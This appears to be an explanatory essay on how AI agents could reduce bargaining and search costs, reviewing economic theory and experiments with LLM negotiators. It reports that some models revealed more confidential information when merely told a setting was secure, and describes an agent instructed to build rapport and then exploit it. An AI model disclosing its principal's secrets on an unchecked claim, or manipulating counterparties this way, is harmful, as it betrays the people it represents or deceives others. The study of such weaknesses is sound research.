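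Unlike a person, software can be made to forget an idea. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that relies on this. An inventor and an investor each send an agent into a *trusted execution environment*, secure hardware that runs a program while keeping its data hidden from outsiders. The inventor's agent reveals the whole invention, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor, and if they don't, it deletes everything.

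Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with outside investment, but the inventor, working alone, could make only $400,000 from it. Without protection, the investor could take the idea as soon as the inventor revealed it, so the inventor says nothing and makes $400,000. Inside the secure hardware, the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the investor pays $700,000 and each side gains $300,000.

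Secure hardware can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, who could steal it only by working together. Theft is unprofitable if the invention's value is below a limit that rises with the number of providers, the chance of catching a breach and the penalty. If three providers would have to collude, each breach has a 50% chance of detection and the penalty is $1 million, their formula gives a limit of $21 million. They also allow for agents that make mistakes, in which case a spending cap for the investor's agent and a minimum that the inventor's agent will accept preserve most of the gains.

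Another route is the *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. The inventor could prove that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel without showing the machine. Stephenson and colleagues warn that a buyer who doesn't know what else to ask might expect a forklift and receive an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped a rival programme.

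An NDAI agreement relaxes the assumption that the seller's information has to stay private until there is a deal, but it doesn't address the buyer's private information. In the model, both agents place the same value on the invention once they have seen it, so neither can mislead the other about that value. An investor with a secret plan that makes the invention worth $3 million would still want to hide that plan, whether the bargaining took place inside the hardware or outside it.

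*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market built on the same principle. Buyers' agents had questions to answer and a budget, and vendors' agents offered passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent could read a passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the system erased any passage it didn't buy from its memory. Agents gave better answers when they could inspect passages than when they saw only metadata such as titles. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the idea by letting the inspecting agent send a second agent to buy information that helps the first one decide.

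The experiment tested inspection but not bargaining, because each passage had a fixed price. Every buyer's request included its agent's maximum budget. Disclosing it did no harm here, but a vendor that could change its prices would have had good reason to charge the full amount.

Agents also have to recognise when it is safe to reveal information. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models act as an inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average score was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary setting and 0.45 when it included a claim that the setting was secure. A successful check of the hardware raised the average only to 0.47, and a failed check cut it to 0.09. After a successful check, seven models revealed more, but three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.53.

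Both results are a problem for NDAI agreements. Some models withhold information in the setting meant to let them disclose it, and others reveal more because of a claim anyone could make. The hardware in this experiment was imaginary, and Bottazzi and Park assume that a model feels safer if it reveals more, which may not always be true. But in an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, AI players also formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had a confidential place to negotiate.

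### Trusted mediators

Another proposal is for both sides to tell their true limits to a neutral AI system, which would reveal only whether there is a deal and at what price. This would prevent anyone from using their honesty against them later. The theorem still applies, because the revelation principle already includes a confidential mediator that does this. Each side still gains by giving the mediator a false limit unless the mediator sets prices that reward honesty, and such prices can't secure every mutually beneficial trade without outside money.

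A mediator willing to lose money could make every worthwhile trade happen by charging the buyer the seller's stated limit and paying the seller the buyer's stated limit. Neither could improve their price by lying, so both would be honest. In the used-car example, the buyer would pay $14,000, the owner would receive $16,000, and the mediator would lose $2,000, which is the whole surplus from the trade. The buyer and seller could also cheat the mediator by agreeing to overstate the buyer's limit and understate the seller's.

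Companies that run marketplaces usually want to profit from them. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyzed a broker through whom buyer and seller must trade. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the broker earns the most by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Trades then happen one time in eight and produce half of the first-best surplus, and the broker keeps half of the surplus produced. A company that controlled the agents on both sides could be in this position, and its customers might do better bargaining for themselves.

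A more promising approach relaxes the assumption that each side can refuse any deal it expects to lose from. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a procedure by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that secures every good trade without a subsidy, but some people who already know their own values would expect to lose by taking part. Two firms that trade spare parts all year could agree to the procedure before either knew how badly it would need a particular part. Each would lose on some deals but gain overall. Agents make this more practical because they can apply the same rules to hundreds of small trades, but the firms would need a contract to stop either from pulling out whenever a deal looked bad.

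Competition also helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews earlier work by many economists showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A seller with 50 interested buyers can't gain much by bluffing, and neither can a buyer with 50 sellers to choose from. Agents could relax the assumption of one buyer and one seller simply by contacting more people.

### Nuisances and shared goods

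Larger numbers have the opposite effect when everyone has to agree to the same deal. The usual examples are nuisances, such as noise and smoke, and shared goods, such as parks. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase argued that people could settle such matters by bargaining if bargaining were free. Suppose a workshop makes $300 a month from a noisy machine that does $200 worth of harm to a neighbour. If the workshop has the right to make noise, the neighbour won't pay the $300 it would take to stop it. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the workshop can buy permission for, say, $250. The machine runs either way, and the law only determines whether the workshop has to pay the neighbour.

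This depends on the two sides finding the deal. The workshop doesn't know whether the neighbour's harm is $200 or $400, and the neighbour has an incentive to say $400. Joseph Farrell made this objection in *Information and the Coase Theorem* (1987). One person owns the right to make noise and another might buy it, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it as it does to a car. Farrell also showed that an official who has the power to decide but doesn't know either side's true value can sometimes do better than private bargaining.

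In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues that AI agents could make Coase's bargains practical. He imagines a delivery truck's agent facing a higher price for driving down a street where a child has asthma, and either paying the residents or taking another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a joint price. Krier accepts that courts would still have to enforce the deals and that society would first have to decide who has which rights. He also notes that those rights affect the outcome, since a poor farmer who urgently needs cash might sell permission to pollute at a low price.

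George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite published a result in 1990 that limits what cheaper bargaining can achieve. Suppose a park would cost $60 per resident, and each resident's value for it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. The average value is $100, so a large neighbourhood would almost certainly gain by building it. If every resident has to agree to pay $60, each has a 70% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 49% with two residents, less than 3% with ten, and practically zero with a hundred.

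Charging keener residents more could solve this only if they admitted how keen they were. In a group of 1,000, one person's answer hardly ever decides whether the park goes ahead, so it is safer to claim a value near zero and let others pay. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that under any voluntary scheme, if some people might value the park at less than their share of the cost, the chance of building it falls towards zero as the group grows. Their proof doesn't depend on how easy it is to negotiate, so making negotiation easier doesn't weaken it.

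Krier does discuss people who hold out for more money. He proposes a bargaining club for homeowners who live near a planned building. Each privately enters the smallest payment they would accept, software turns the answers into a single offer to the developer, and everyone receives the same payment. He argues that homeowners wouldn't benefit from exaggerating, because it could make the deal fail without increasing their share.

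Paying every owner the same amount can block a worthwhile project. Suppose three owners would accept $5,000, $8,000 and $20,000 as compensation for the harm it causes them. An equal payment that satisfies all three has to be $20,000 each, or $60,000 in total for $33,000 worth of harm. A developer who would pay at most $50,000 gives up, and the project's $17,000 of surplus is lost. The third owner can also raise everyone's payment by claiming to need $22,000. Paying each owner only the amount they enter would reduce the total to $33,000 if they were honest, but it would give all three a reason to exaggerate.

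Krier's stronger remedies are a tax on the price that each owner claims and a rule that people who block a project must compensate those who lose out as a result. Both could work by making refusal expensive, but participation would then no longer be voluntary. Governments already build parks this way, by taxing residents whether or not they want one. Agents might help a government learn what residents want, but the park gets built because residents have to pay for it. Voluntary deals are more likely to work in the small cases where Krier expects agents to start, such as sharing chores or setting an office thermostat, because only a few people have to agree.

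Two readers raised further objections in replies to the essay on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute. One expected bottlenecks as the number of negotiations grew, and doubted that suppliers would find it worthwhile to use computing power to bargain with every consumer. The other pointed out that some effort is useful because it shows what people really want. A resident who gives up an evening to object at a planning meeting probably cares about the outcome. If agents can object for all residents without any effort from them, the developer can no longer tell which residents care.

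## The cost of finding a trading partner

Before a buyer and a seller can bargain over terms, one of them has to find the other. Search is the work of finding each additional possible partner or offer. Used-car buyers in Cox Automotive's survey spent more than twice as long researching and shopping online as they did with the seller they bought from, so faster search could save them more time than faster bargaining.

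Search can also increase the surplus if it finds the buyer a better match, and not just a lower price for the same thing.

### When to stop looking

*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) began the economic theory of search with the observation that sellers ask different prices for the same product and no buyer knows them all. In Chicago in February 1959, 27 dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet after an average amount of haggling. Stigler argued that a buyer should keep collecting quotes until the expected saving from one more equals the cost of getting it.

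McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, show that a buyer who gets quotes one at a time does best by setting a cutoff and accepting the first price at or below it. Suppose prices are spread evenly from $100 to $200, each quote costs c dollars, and the lowest price so far is p.

1. The next quote is lower than p with probability (p − 100)/100.
2. If it is lower, it lies on average halfway between $100 and p, so it saves (p − 100)/2.
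3. The expected saving from one more quote is the product of these, (p − 100)²/200.
4. The cutoff is the price at which this saving equals c, so p = 100 + √(200c).

If each quote costs the buyer $2, the cutoff is $120. One seller in five asks $120 or less, so the buyer needs five quotes on average. If an agent reduces the cost of a quote to 2 cents, the cutoff falls to $102 and the buyer needs 50 quotes on average.

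| | $2 a quote | 2 cents a quote |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price the buyer accepts | $120 | $102 |
| Average number of quotes | 5 | 50 |
| Average spending on search | $10 | $1 |
| Average price paid | $110 | $101 |
| Average total cost | $120 | $102 |

The buyer is $18 better off. Half of this comes from spending less on search, which is a real reduction in transaction costs, and the other $9 is a transfer from sellers. Each quote costs 99% less than before, but the buyer asks ten times as many sellers, all of whom have to reply, so spending on search falls by only 90%.

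The lower price can reflect a real saving if the cheaper sellers have lower costs. If one seller charges $9 less than another because it uses $9 less labour and material, buying from the cheaper one frees those resources for other uses. Cheaper quotes can also create new trades. When each quote costs $2, a buyer who would pay at most $115 doesn't start looking, because the expected total cost is $120. At 2 cents a quote, the expected total cost is $102, so this buyer enters the market and gains $13 on average.

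The benefit of each extra quote shrinks quickly. The standard deviation of the Chevrolet prices was $42. If the prices followed a bell curve, asking two dealers instead of one would save $24 on average. Asking ten would save $65, but the tenth dealer would contribute about $2 of that.

Finding a buyer for a used car is much harder than comparing quotes for a new one. Stigler estimated that fewer than one family in a hundred would be a possible buyer of even a popular model in the next month, so approaching families at random would cost a seller over a hundred times as much per useful reply as approaching only possible buyers. Classified advertisements and dealers both help buyers and sellers find each other, and Stigler thought a dealer's main service was to provide a meeting place. An agent that could identify possible buyers cheaply would compete for part of the margin that dealers such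 as CarMax earn.

### Diamond's paradox

So far, the prices have stayed the same however buyers search. But if nobody pays more than $120, sellers who ask $150 sell nothing and have to change their prices. Diamond (1971), in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, found that when sellers respond to buyers, prices can settle at the level a monopolist would choose.

In McMillan and Rothschild's simple version, many stores can supply a product for $1, every buyer values it at $2, and visiting a store costs 10 cents. Suppose the lowest price anywhere is $1.50. The store that charges it can raise its price by 9 cents without losing any buyer who has already walked in, because going elsewhere would cost 10 cents and save at most 9. The same reasoning applies to any lowest price below $2, so all the stores end up charging $2.

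Adding stores or making search cheaper doesn't change this. If a visit costs one cent, the same argument works with smaller price rises and still ends at $2. Ellison (2022) points out in *Consumer Search* that the price in Diamond's model jumps from cost to the monopoly level as soon as search costs anything. An agent that reduced the cost of a quote from $2 to 2 cents would therefore leave prices unchanged.

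If the $2 example were literally true, the market would close, because nobody would pay 10 cents to visit a store and gain nothing there. This doesn't happen in Diamond's original model because people buy more when the price is lower, so they still gain something at the monopoly price.

Diamond cautioned that the result "rests heavily on several assumptions". One is that every store attracts the same share of shoppers whatever it charged in the past. If stores could earn a reputation for low prices, Diamond expected prices to settle below the monopoly level, though still above cost. Adam, in *Competitive Prices in Markets with Search and Information Frictions*, considers buyers who can see how prices are distributed within different groups of sellers and can start with the cheapest group. Prices then return to the competitive level, even though each search still costs something. An agent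 with good records of past prices could help buyers identify the cheapest group.

The price also depends on who names it. McMillan and Rothschild note that it would be $1 instead of $2 if buyers made the offers, stores could only accept or refuse, and stores lost something by waiting for another customer. An agent that could make a truly final offer might therefore affect prices more than one that only collected quotes.

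Buyers look for a suitable product as well as a low price. *Persuasion Produces the (Diamond) Paradox* (Whitmeyer, 2020) models a market in which each seller decides how much to reveal to visitors about how well its product would suit them. In this model, buyers don't shop around, and sellers earn monopoly profits. If sellers advertise their prices, buyers still don't shop around, but prices fall to cost. An AI agent that can read every price may still depend on sellers for information about how well their products suit the buyer.

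### Why online prices still differ

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Price Search* (2014) describes the internet as "sort of a laboratory" for what happens when comparing prices becomes easier. By the time *Research Note—Online Price Dispersion* appeared, many studies had found that online sellers still charged different prices for identical products.

One reason shops charge different prices for the same product is that only some buyers compare prices. Suppose two shops can each supply a product for $1 and every buyer would pay up to $2. Half of the buyers have an agent that checks both prices for free. The other half buy from whichever shop they visit, and split evenly between the two. If both shops charged $2, either could win all the agents' business by charging $1.99. If both charged close to $1, either would earn more by charging $2 and selling only to buyers who don't compare.

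Neither shop can settle on one price, so each varies its price unpredictably between $1.33 and $2. At $1.33 a shop is certain to win the agents' business, so it sells to three quarters of all buyers and makes 33 cents from each. At $2 it sells to one quarter and makes $1 from each. The shop earns 25 cents per buyer in the market at either price, or at any price in between.

Buyers with agents pay $1.45 on average, and the others pay $1.55. If nobody compared prices, everyone would pay $2. If 90% of buyers had agents, the average price would fall to $1.10, but prices would still vary. In Ellison's more general version of this model, prices get close to cost only when nearly everyone compares them or search costs are close to zero. In the two-shop example, the entire price reduction is a transfer from sellers to buyers, because every buyer would have bought at $2 anyway.

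Advertising can have a similar effect. McMillan and Rothschild describe a model by Butters in which sellers pay to send advertisements to random buyers, who buy from the cheapest seller they hear from. Sellers with high prices survive because some buyers receive no better offer. *Research Note—Online Price Dispersion* also attributes price differences between online retailers to their service and how well known they are. An agent told to find the lowest price could ignore a well-known name, but a buyer might still want to pay for reliable delivery. Some sellers also deliberately make their prices hard to compare.

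When products differ, cheaper search can help buyers find a more suitable product as well as a lower price. In one of Ellison's models, there are two sellers, and each buyer pays to learn the price and qualities of one product at a time. Suppose each product's value varies among buyers, spread evenly over a $20 range. If it costs $2.50 to inspect a product, half of the buyers inspect both, and the sellers charge $13.33 above cost. When the inspection cost drops to 2.5 cents, 95% of buyers inspect both, and that markup falls to $10.26.

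The average buyer then saves $3.70 in search costs and pays $3.07 less, but gets a product worth only 42 cents more to them, which is the entire gain from better matching. That gain would be larger with more sellers to choose from. *Pricing, product diversity, and search costs* suggests another possible gain. In its model, costly search leads too many firms to enter the market, so lower search costs could reduce the resources spent on launching surplus products.

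### Matching workers with jobs

Better matches raise output more directly in the labour market, because a worker who suits a job better can produce more. Economists usually study job search with a model that Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed. In this model, unemployed workers and firms with vacancies look for each other, and a *matching function* relates the number of meetings each month to the numbers of unemployed workers and vacancies. When a worker and a firm meet, they bargain over the wage. Firms post vacancies until the expected profit from one more no longer covers its cost.

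In the basic version, all matches are equally productive, so better search can raise output only by reducing unemployment. Suppose 2% of employed people lose their jobs each month and 38% of unemployed people find one. Unemployment then stays at 5%, because as many people find jobs as lose them. If better search doubled the job-finding rate to 76%, unemployment would fall to 2.6% and about 2.6% more people would be at work. Even instant matching could raise employment by only about 5%, since 95% of workers already have jobs.

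Each side's search also affects other searchers. A firm that posts another vacancy makes it easier for workers to find jobs but harder for other firms to fill theirs, and it considers neither effect when deciding whether to post. The economist Arthur Hosios showed in 1990 that the two effects cancel out only if each side's share of the surplus equals its contribution to matching, measured as the percentage rise in matches when that side grows by 1%.

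Suppose 1% more job seekers would produce 0.7% more matches, and 1% more vacancies would produce 0.3% more. Suppose also that a vacancy has a 50% chance of being filled this month and that each match creates a surplus of $10,000. Of that 50% chance, 35 percentage points represent hires that other firms would otherwise have made, so an extra vacancy adds only 0.15 matches on average, worth $1,500.

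- If workers get 70% of the surplus, the firm expects to gain 50% of $3,000, which is $1,500. Its gain equals the benefit to society, so it posts a vacancy only if doing so is worth the cost.
- If workers get 50%, the firm expects to gain $2,500. It would spend $2,000 on a vacancy that creates only $1,500 of surplus.

Ordinary bargaining does not guarantee efficient shares. A tougher negotiating agent that wins a larger share for one side also changes how hard both sides search, so a transfer between them can also change the total surplus. With the numbers above, agents that raised workers' share from 50% to 70% would prevent wasteful vacancies, but raising it to 90% would discourage useful ones.

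### Better search and choosier workers

Martellini and Menzio (2020), in *Declining Search Frictions, Unemployment, and Growth*, found that American unemployment and vacancies swung widely between 1927 and 2018 but had no long-run trend. The relationship between the two was the same in 2018 as in the late 1940s. The telephone and the internet made search easier over this period, so if better search reduced unemployment, unemployment should have fallen a great deal.

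Their explanation is that better search has two offsetting effects. Workers and firms meet more often, but they also become choosier because it is easier to find someone else. Suppose an unemployed worker finds two vacancies a month and one in ten is good enough to take, which gives the worker about a 20% chance of finding a job each month. If better search lets the worker find four vacancies a month, but the worker raises their standards so that only one in 20 is good enough, the chance is still about 20%. Unemployment doesn't change, but the jobs people take suit them better, so they produce more.

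This result requires both sides to judge a match before they commit to it. Martellini and Menzio call such a match an *inspection good*. If a firm and a worker could learn how well they suited each other only by working together, they would have no reason to turn each other down when they met, so more meetings would speed up hiring and lower unemployment. The result still holds if an interview gives only a rough indication of how well they suit each other.

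The two effects cancel exactly only if the quality of matches follows a *Pareto distribution*, in which raising the minimum standard by a given percentage always rules out the same share of the remaining matches. If α, which measures how quickly good matches become rare, is 5, raising the standard by 10% rules out 38% of the matches that were acceptable before. Unemployment benefits and the cost of a vacancy must also grow as fast as productivity, which they do if both are tied to wages.

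The size of the productivity gain depends on α:

1. The share of matches above a standard R is proportional to 1/R^α.
2. If meetings double, this share has to halve to keep the job-finding rate constant, so R rises by a factor of 2^(1/α).
3. Average productivity rises in proportion to R.

Doubling the number of meetings raises productivity by 15% if α is 5, but by only 7% if α is 10, because very good matches are then rarer. If meetings grow by g% a year, productivity grows by about g/α% a year. By contrast, the buyer who searched for prices between $100 and $200 could never pay less than $100, so getting more quotes helped less and less. A Pareto distribution has no such limit, so a better match is always possible.

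Martellini and Menzio used the number of applications per vacancy to estimate how fast meetings had grown. It rose from 24 in the early 1980s to between 31 and 59 on two job sites around 2011. Using the midpoint of the later range, that is growth of about 2.2% a year. They attribute about five sixths of this growth to better search technology and the rest to a larger labour force, since people find more possible partners in a bigger market.

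Dividing 2.2% by an α of 5 gives an extra 0.44 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or 23% of the growth in American output per worker between 1982 and 2011. An α of 10 gives 0.22 points, or 11%. Martellini and Menzio chose these values as reasonable and conservative rather than estimating them. Other studies they cite put α at 3.6 and 2.5, which would give 0.6 and 0.9 points.

Martellini and Menzio acknowledge that applications are an imperfect measure of meetings. If applying becomes easier, people apply for jobs that suit them less well, and the figures overstate the improvement in search. If people screen vacancies more carefully before applying, the figures understate it. AI agents would make the overstatement much worse. If an agent sent 500 applications for every person, search would look much better by this measure, even if everyone ended up in the job they would have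 had anyway.

The gains also differ between workers. *Jacks of All Trades and Masters of One* (Martellini and Menzio, 2021) finds that better search does little for people who are about equally productive in any job in their labour market, and much more for specialists whose productivity varies a lot between jobs. An agent could raise output a good deal by finding a research chemist the one laboratory that needs their speciality, but probably not by finding a cashier a different supermarket.

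### The dispute over growth

In the preliminary Federal Reserve Board working paper *Declining Search Frictions, Unemployment, and Growth Revisited*, Córdoba, Isojärvi and Li (2025) argue that the Pareto and inspection conditions are sufficient but not necessary for steady unemployment. Martellini and Menzio also assumed that every part of the distribution of match quality grows by the same percentage. Steady unemployment doesn't require this assumption, and the assumption itself turns better search into permanent growth.

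Córdoba and colleagues' main counterexample is an *exponential* distribution, in which very good matches are rarer than in a Pareto distribution. Each doubling of meetings then raises the minimum standard by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Unemployment can still stay flat, but productivity growth fades towards zero. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and the first doubling adds 15 under either distribution. After three doublings, productivity is about 152 with the Pareto distribution and 145 with the exponential one. After ten, it is about 400 with the Pareto distribution and 250 with the exponential one.

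At 2.2% a year, the number of meetings takes more than 30 years to double, so the two distributions would be hard to tell apart in the data Martellini and Menzio used. Their estimate for 1982–2011 could be about right even if the gains later fade. The difference between the distributions matters more for AI agents, which could increase the number of contacts much faster. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and neither a fourfold nor a 2.5-fold rise in productivity seems believable from better matching alone, so the supply of better matches probably runs out at some point.

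Córdoba and colleagues raise a similar objection. In both models, removing search costs entirely has an infinite benefit, because people can hold out for ever better matches. In the standard model without differences in match quality, the benefit can't exceed the extra output that unemployed people could produce.

They also show how unemployment could stay flat without any lasting effect on growth if search technology improves for only one side of the market and the other side becomes a bottleneck. With one matching function of the type they use, workers and firms who start with 100 meetings a month would have 133 if workers' search became twice as effective and 182 if it became ten times as effective, but never more than 200. This could happen if applicants used agents while employers still read applications and held interviews themselves. Meetings would level off even as the agents kept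 improving, and workers would have no reason to keep raising their standards.

Flat unemployment is weak evidence that better search raised productivity, because it is consistent with lasting growth, fading growth and no growth. Córdoba and colleagues don't estimate how much search has contributed to growth. They call for research on which side of the market has benefited from better search, and on how far improvement on one side can make up for a lack of improvement on the other.

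More direct evidence comes from Norway, where Bhuller, Kostol and Vigtel (2019) studied how broadband internet reached different places at different times. Martellini and Menzio report that after broadband arrived, firms filled vacancies 7% faster, unemployed people found jobs more quickly, and the wages of people hired from unemployment rose by 3%. Wages may have risen because workers found jobs in which they produced more. Part of the rise may instead be a transfer from employers, because workers who can easily find another job can bargain for a larger share of what they produce.

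## How well AI agents negotiate

The models in the previous sections assume that bargainers never misjudge an offer, but an AI agent can save its principal hours of haggling and still agree to a bad deal. Experiments on AI negotiators therefore need to measure how much surplus the agents create, who gets it, and how often an agent accepts a deal that leaves its own principal worse off.

If an agent paid $16,500 for the used car that the buyer values at $16,000, the trade would still create the full $2,000 of surplus, but the buyer would lose $500. A buyer who expects mistakes like that has to check every deal, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

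### A negotiation with a computed benchmark

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a manufacturer that makes a product for $30 a unit bargains with a retailer that resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, but the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely.

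The quantity ordered determines the size of the surplus, which the payment then divides. Demand varies around its average, so if the busier retailer orders 80 units, it can expect to sell about 76 of them, for $4,560. Making all 80 costs $2,400, leaving a surplus of about $2,160. The retailer with lower demand should order 40 units, for a surplus of about $960. If a manufacturer that can't tell the two apart sells 60 units to either, the surplus falls by 17% with the busier retailer and by 38% with the other.

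The busier retailer also has a reason to pretend that demand is low, because the manufacturer might then accept a smaller payment. Liang and Xu computed what perfectly rational bargainers would do. If the manufacturer made the first offer, it would propose terms that only the busier retailer would accept, and the other retailer would make a counter-offer that the manufacturer would accept in the second round. If the retailer made the first offer, the two would agree at once. Such bargainers would always reach a deal, after 1.25 rounds on average.

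The main experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations, each between two copies of the same model. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of them and created 95.4% of the first-best surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average.

| | Deals reached | Share of first-best surplus | Average rounds | Contracts that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
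| Middle models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Computed benchmark | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | 0.0% |

Most of the missing 4.6% came from badly chosen quantities. Failed negotiations accounted for 1.1 percentage points, and contracts that lost money for one side accounted for 0.6. When manufacturers made the first offer, they proposed about 60 units on average, a compromise that suits neither retailer and took further rounds to correct. The strongest models took the most rounds but ended up with the best quantities.

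The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to these negotiations. It covers cases where neither side can be sure that a trade is worth making, but here the product costs $30 and sells for $60, so it is worth trading with either retailer. The manufacturer also has no private information. The benchmark therefore reaches 100%, compared with 84% in Chatterjee and Samuelson's example. Used-car dealers face a harder problem because both sides have private information and some buyers and sellers shouldn't trade with each other.

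Liang and Xu also calculated how much surplus the extra rounds would destroy if delay reduced a deal's value. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides, each round destroys 10% of a deal's remaining value, and the agents' share of the first-best surplus falls from 95.2% to 74.7%. With factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, it falls from 95.0% to 61.2%. Adjusting for delay also changes the ranking of models. The share created by Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the test, falls from 98.7% to 50.8% because it took 3.75 rounds on average.

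Liang and Xu describe these figures as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses, because a round between two agents takes seconds. If two extra rounds on the used car take 20 seconds, and waiting a year would cost 10% of the $2,000 surplus, the delay costs about a hundredth of a cent. If someone had to approve each offer and took a day each time, the two extra rounds would cost about $1 in delay and probably more in the approver's time. The stress test is more relevant when the talks could collapse in any round, for example because another buyer might turn up.

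When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the instructions, so that agents had no reason to expect a loss from waiting, negotiations took an average of 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39. The theory of bargaining suggests that talks would last longer under these conditions. The agents still created about as much surplus as before.

### Setting an agent's patience

In Rubinstein's bargaining game, patience brings a player a larger share. A person's patience depends on their cost of delay, but a principal who wants a larger share can write any discount factor into an agent's instructions. Liang and Xu therefore distinguish *economic patience*, which reflects the principal's real cost of delay, from *strategic patience*, the discount factor the agent uses when it bargains.

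The discount factor had a large effect on who got the surplus. Buyers' agents got 71% of it when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's agent's was 0.4, and 40% when those values were reversed. The computed benchmarks for perfect calculators were about 91% and 13%, so the agents split the surplus more evenly in both cases.

Agents sometimes earned more when their instructions misstated the discount factor. Liang and Xu tested three discount factors for one side's agent while the other side's stayed at 0.9. For sellers whose true factor was 0.9, all nine models earned the most on average with honest instructions. For buyers with the same true factor, five of the nine did better with a lower one, possibly because they settled sooner. GPT-5-mini, for example, earned $234 more per negotiation as a buyer with 0.7. For sellers whose true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the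 most when their instructions exaggerated it to 0.9.

These gains depend on each agent knowing the other's discount factor and accepting it as true. In a real negotiation, the other side would hear only a claim, and a seller loses nothing by claiming to be patient. If both principals exaggerated, much of the advantage would probably cancel out. Liang and Xu left both possibilities to future work.

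Patience explained only about 14% of the variation in buyers' shares in Liang and Xu's experiment. The four experimental factors together explained 15%, and patience accounted for 90% of that.

### Stronger and weaker agents

Project Deal tested whether a stronger model gets the person it represents better prices for real belongings. The experiment ran four parallel markets. In one, 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total led to actual exchanges. That market and one other used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the remaining two, each of the 69 employees had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

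In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold through an Opus agent in one and a Haiku agent in the other. Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Using all 782 deals from the four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was $20.05, so the side with the stronger model gained 12–13% of the price at the other side's expense.

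Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Some of those deals may have been worthwhile trades that Haiku would have missed, which would have added to the total surplus. Others may have been for items that a Haiku user would otherwise have bought. The all-Opus market that led to real exchanges produced 186 deals and the other three markets averaged 199, so there is no sign that stronger agents increased the total number of trades.

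The employees with weaker agents didn't notice, and people who can't tell that their agent is losing them money have little reason to replace it. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If each choice were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

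Anthropic calls this experiment a pilot with self-selected participants. They were Anthropic employees trading with colleagues, and the company gave each of them $100 to spend. No group of employees bargained for themselves, so the experiment can't show whether agents made more or better trades than people would have. Anthropic reported prices and deals but did not estimate the total surplus. When asked whether they would pay for such a service, 46% of participants said yes, which suggests that many found it useful.

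Liang and Xu's results partly support the finding that stronger models get better prices. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it kept 65% of the surplus. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept 48%. Total surplus barely changed, so here too the advantage came at the other side's expense.

When models from different companies bargained, however, a model's strength did not reliably predict its share of the surplus. The strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all created nearly the full surplus when they dealt with copies of themselves. But against the other two companies' models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Gemini opened with aggressive offers, and the others gave way. Liang and Xu cannot say what in the companies' training produces these habits, and newer versions may behave differently.

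### What the instructions change

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had people compete to write the best instructions for AI agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. By Liang and Xu's count, 286 people took part and their agents held 182,812 negotiations. Some negotiations concerned only the price of a chair. Others covered several terms of a lease or a job offer, so the two sides could create surplus by trading concessions. For example, a landlord who wants to avoid empty flats and a tenant on a tight budget can both gain from a longer lease at a lower rent.

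Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for dominance and for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy. Warm agents reached more deals but got less for themselves in those deals, while dominant agents got more. Warm agents also created more total value in the lease and job negotiations. This advantage disappeared among completed deals, so it came from reaching agreement more often rather than from finding better terms. For the argument about output, the higher rate of agreement matters more than the effect on price, because each worthwhile deal that would otherwise have failed adds surplus.

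MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. One agent had instructions to win ruthlessly, without regard to fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. Another, called Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal, and it did both well.

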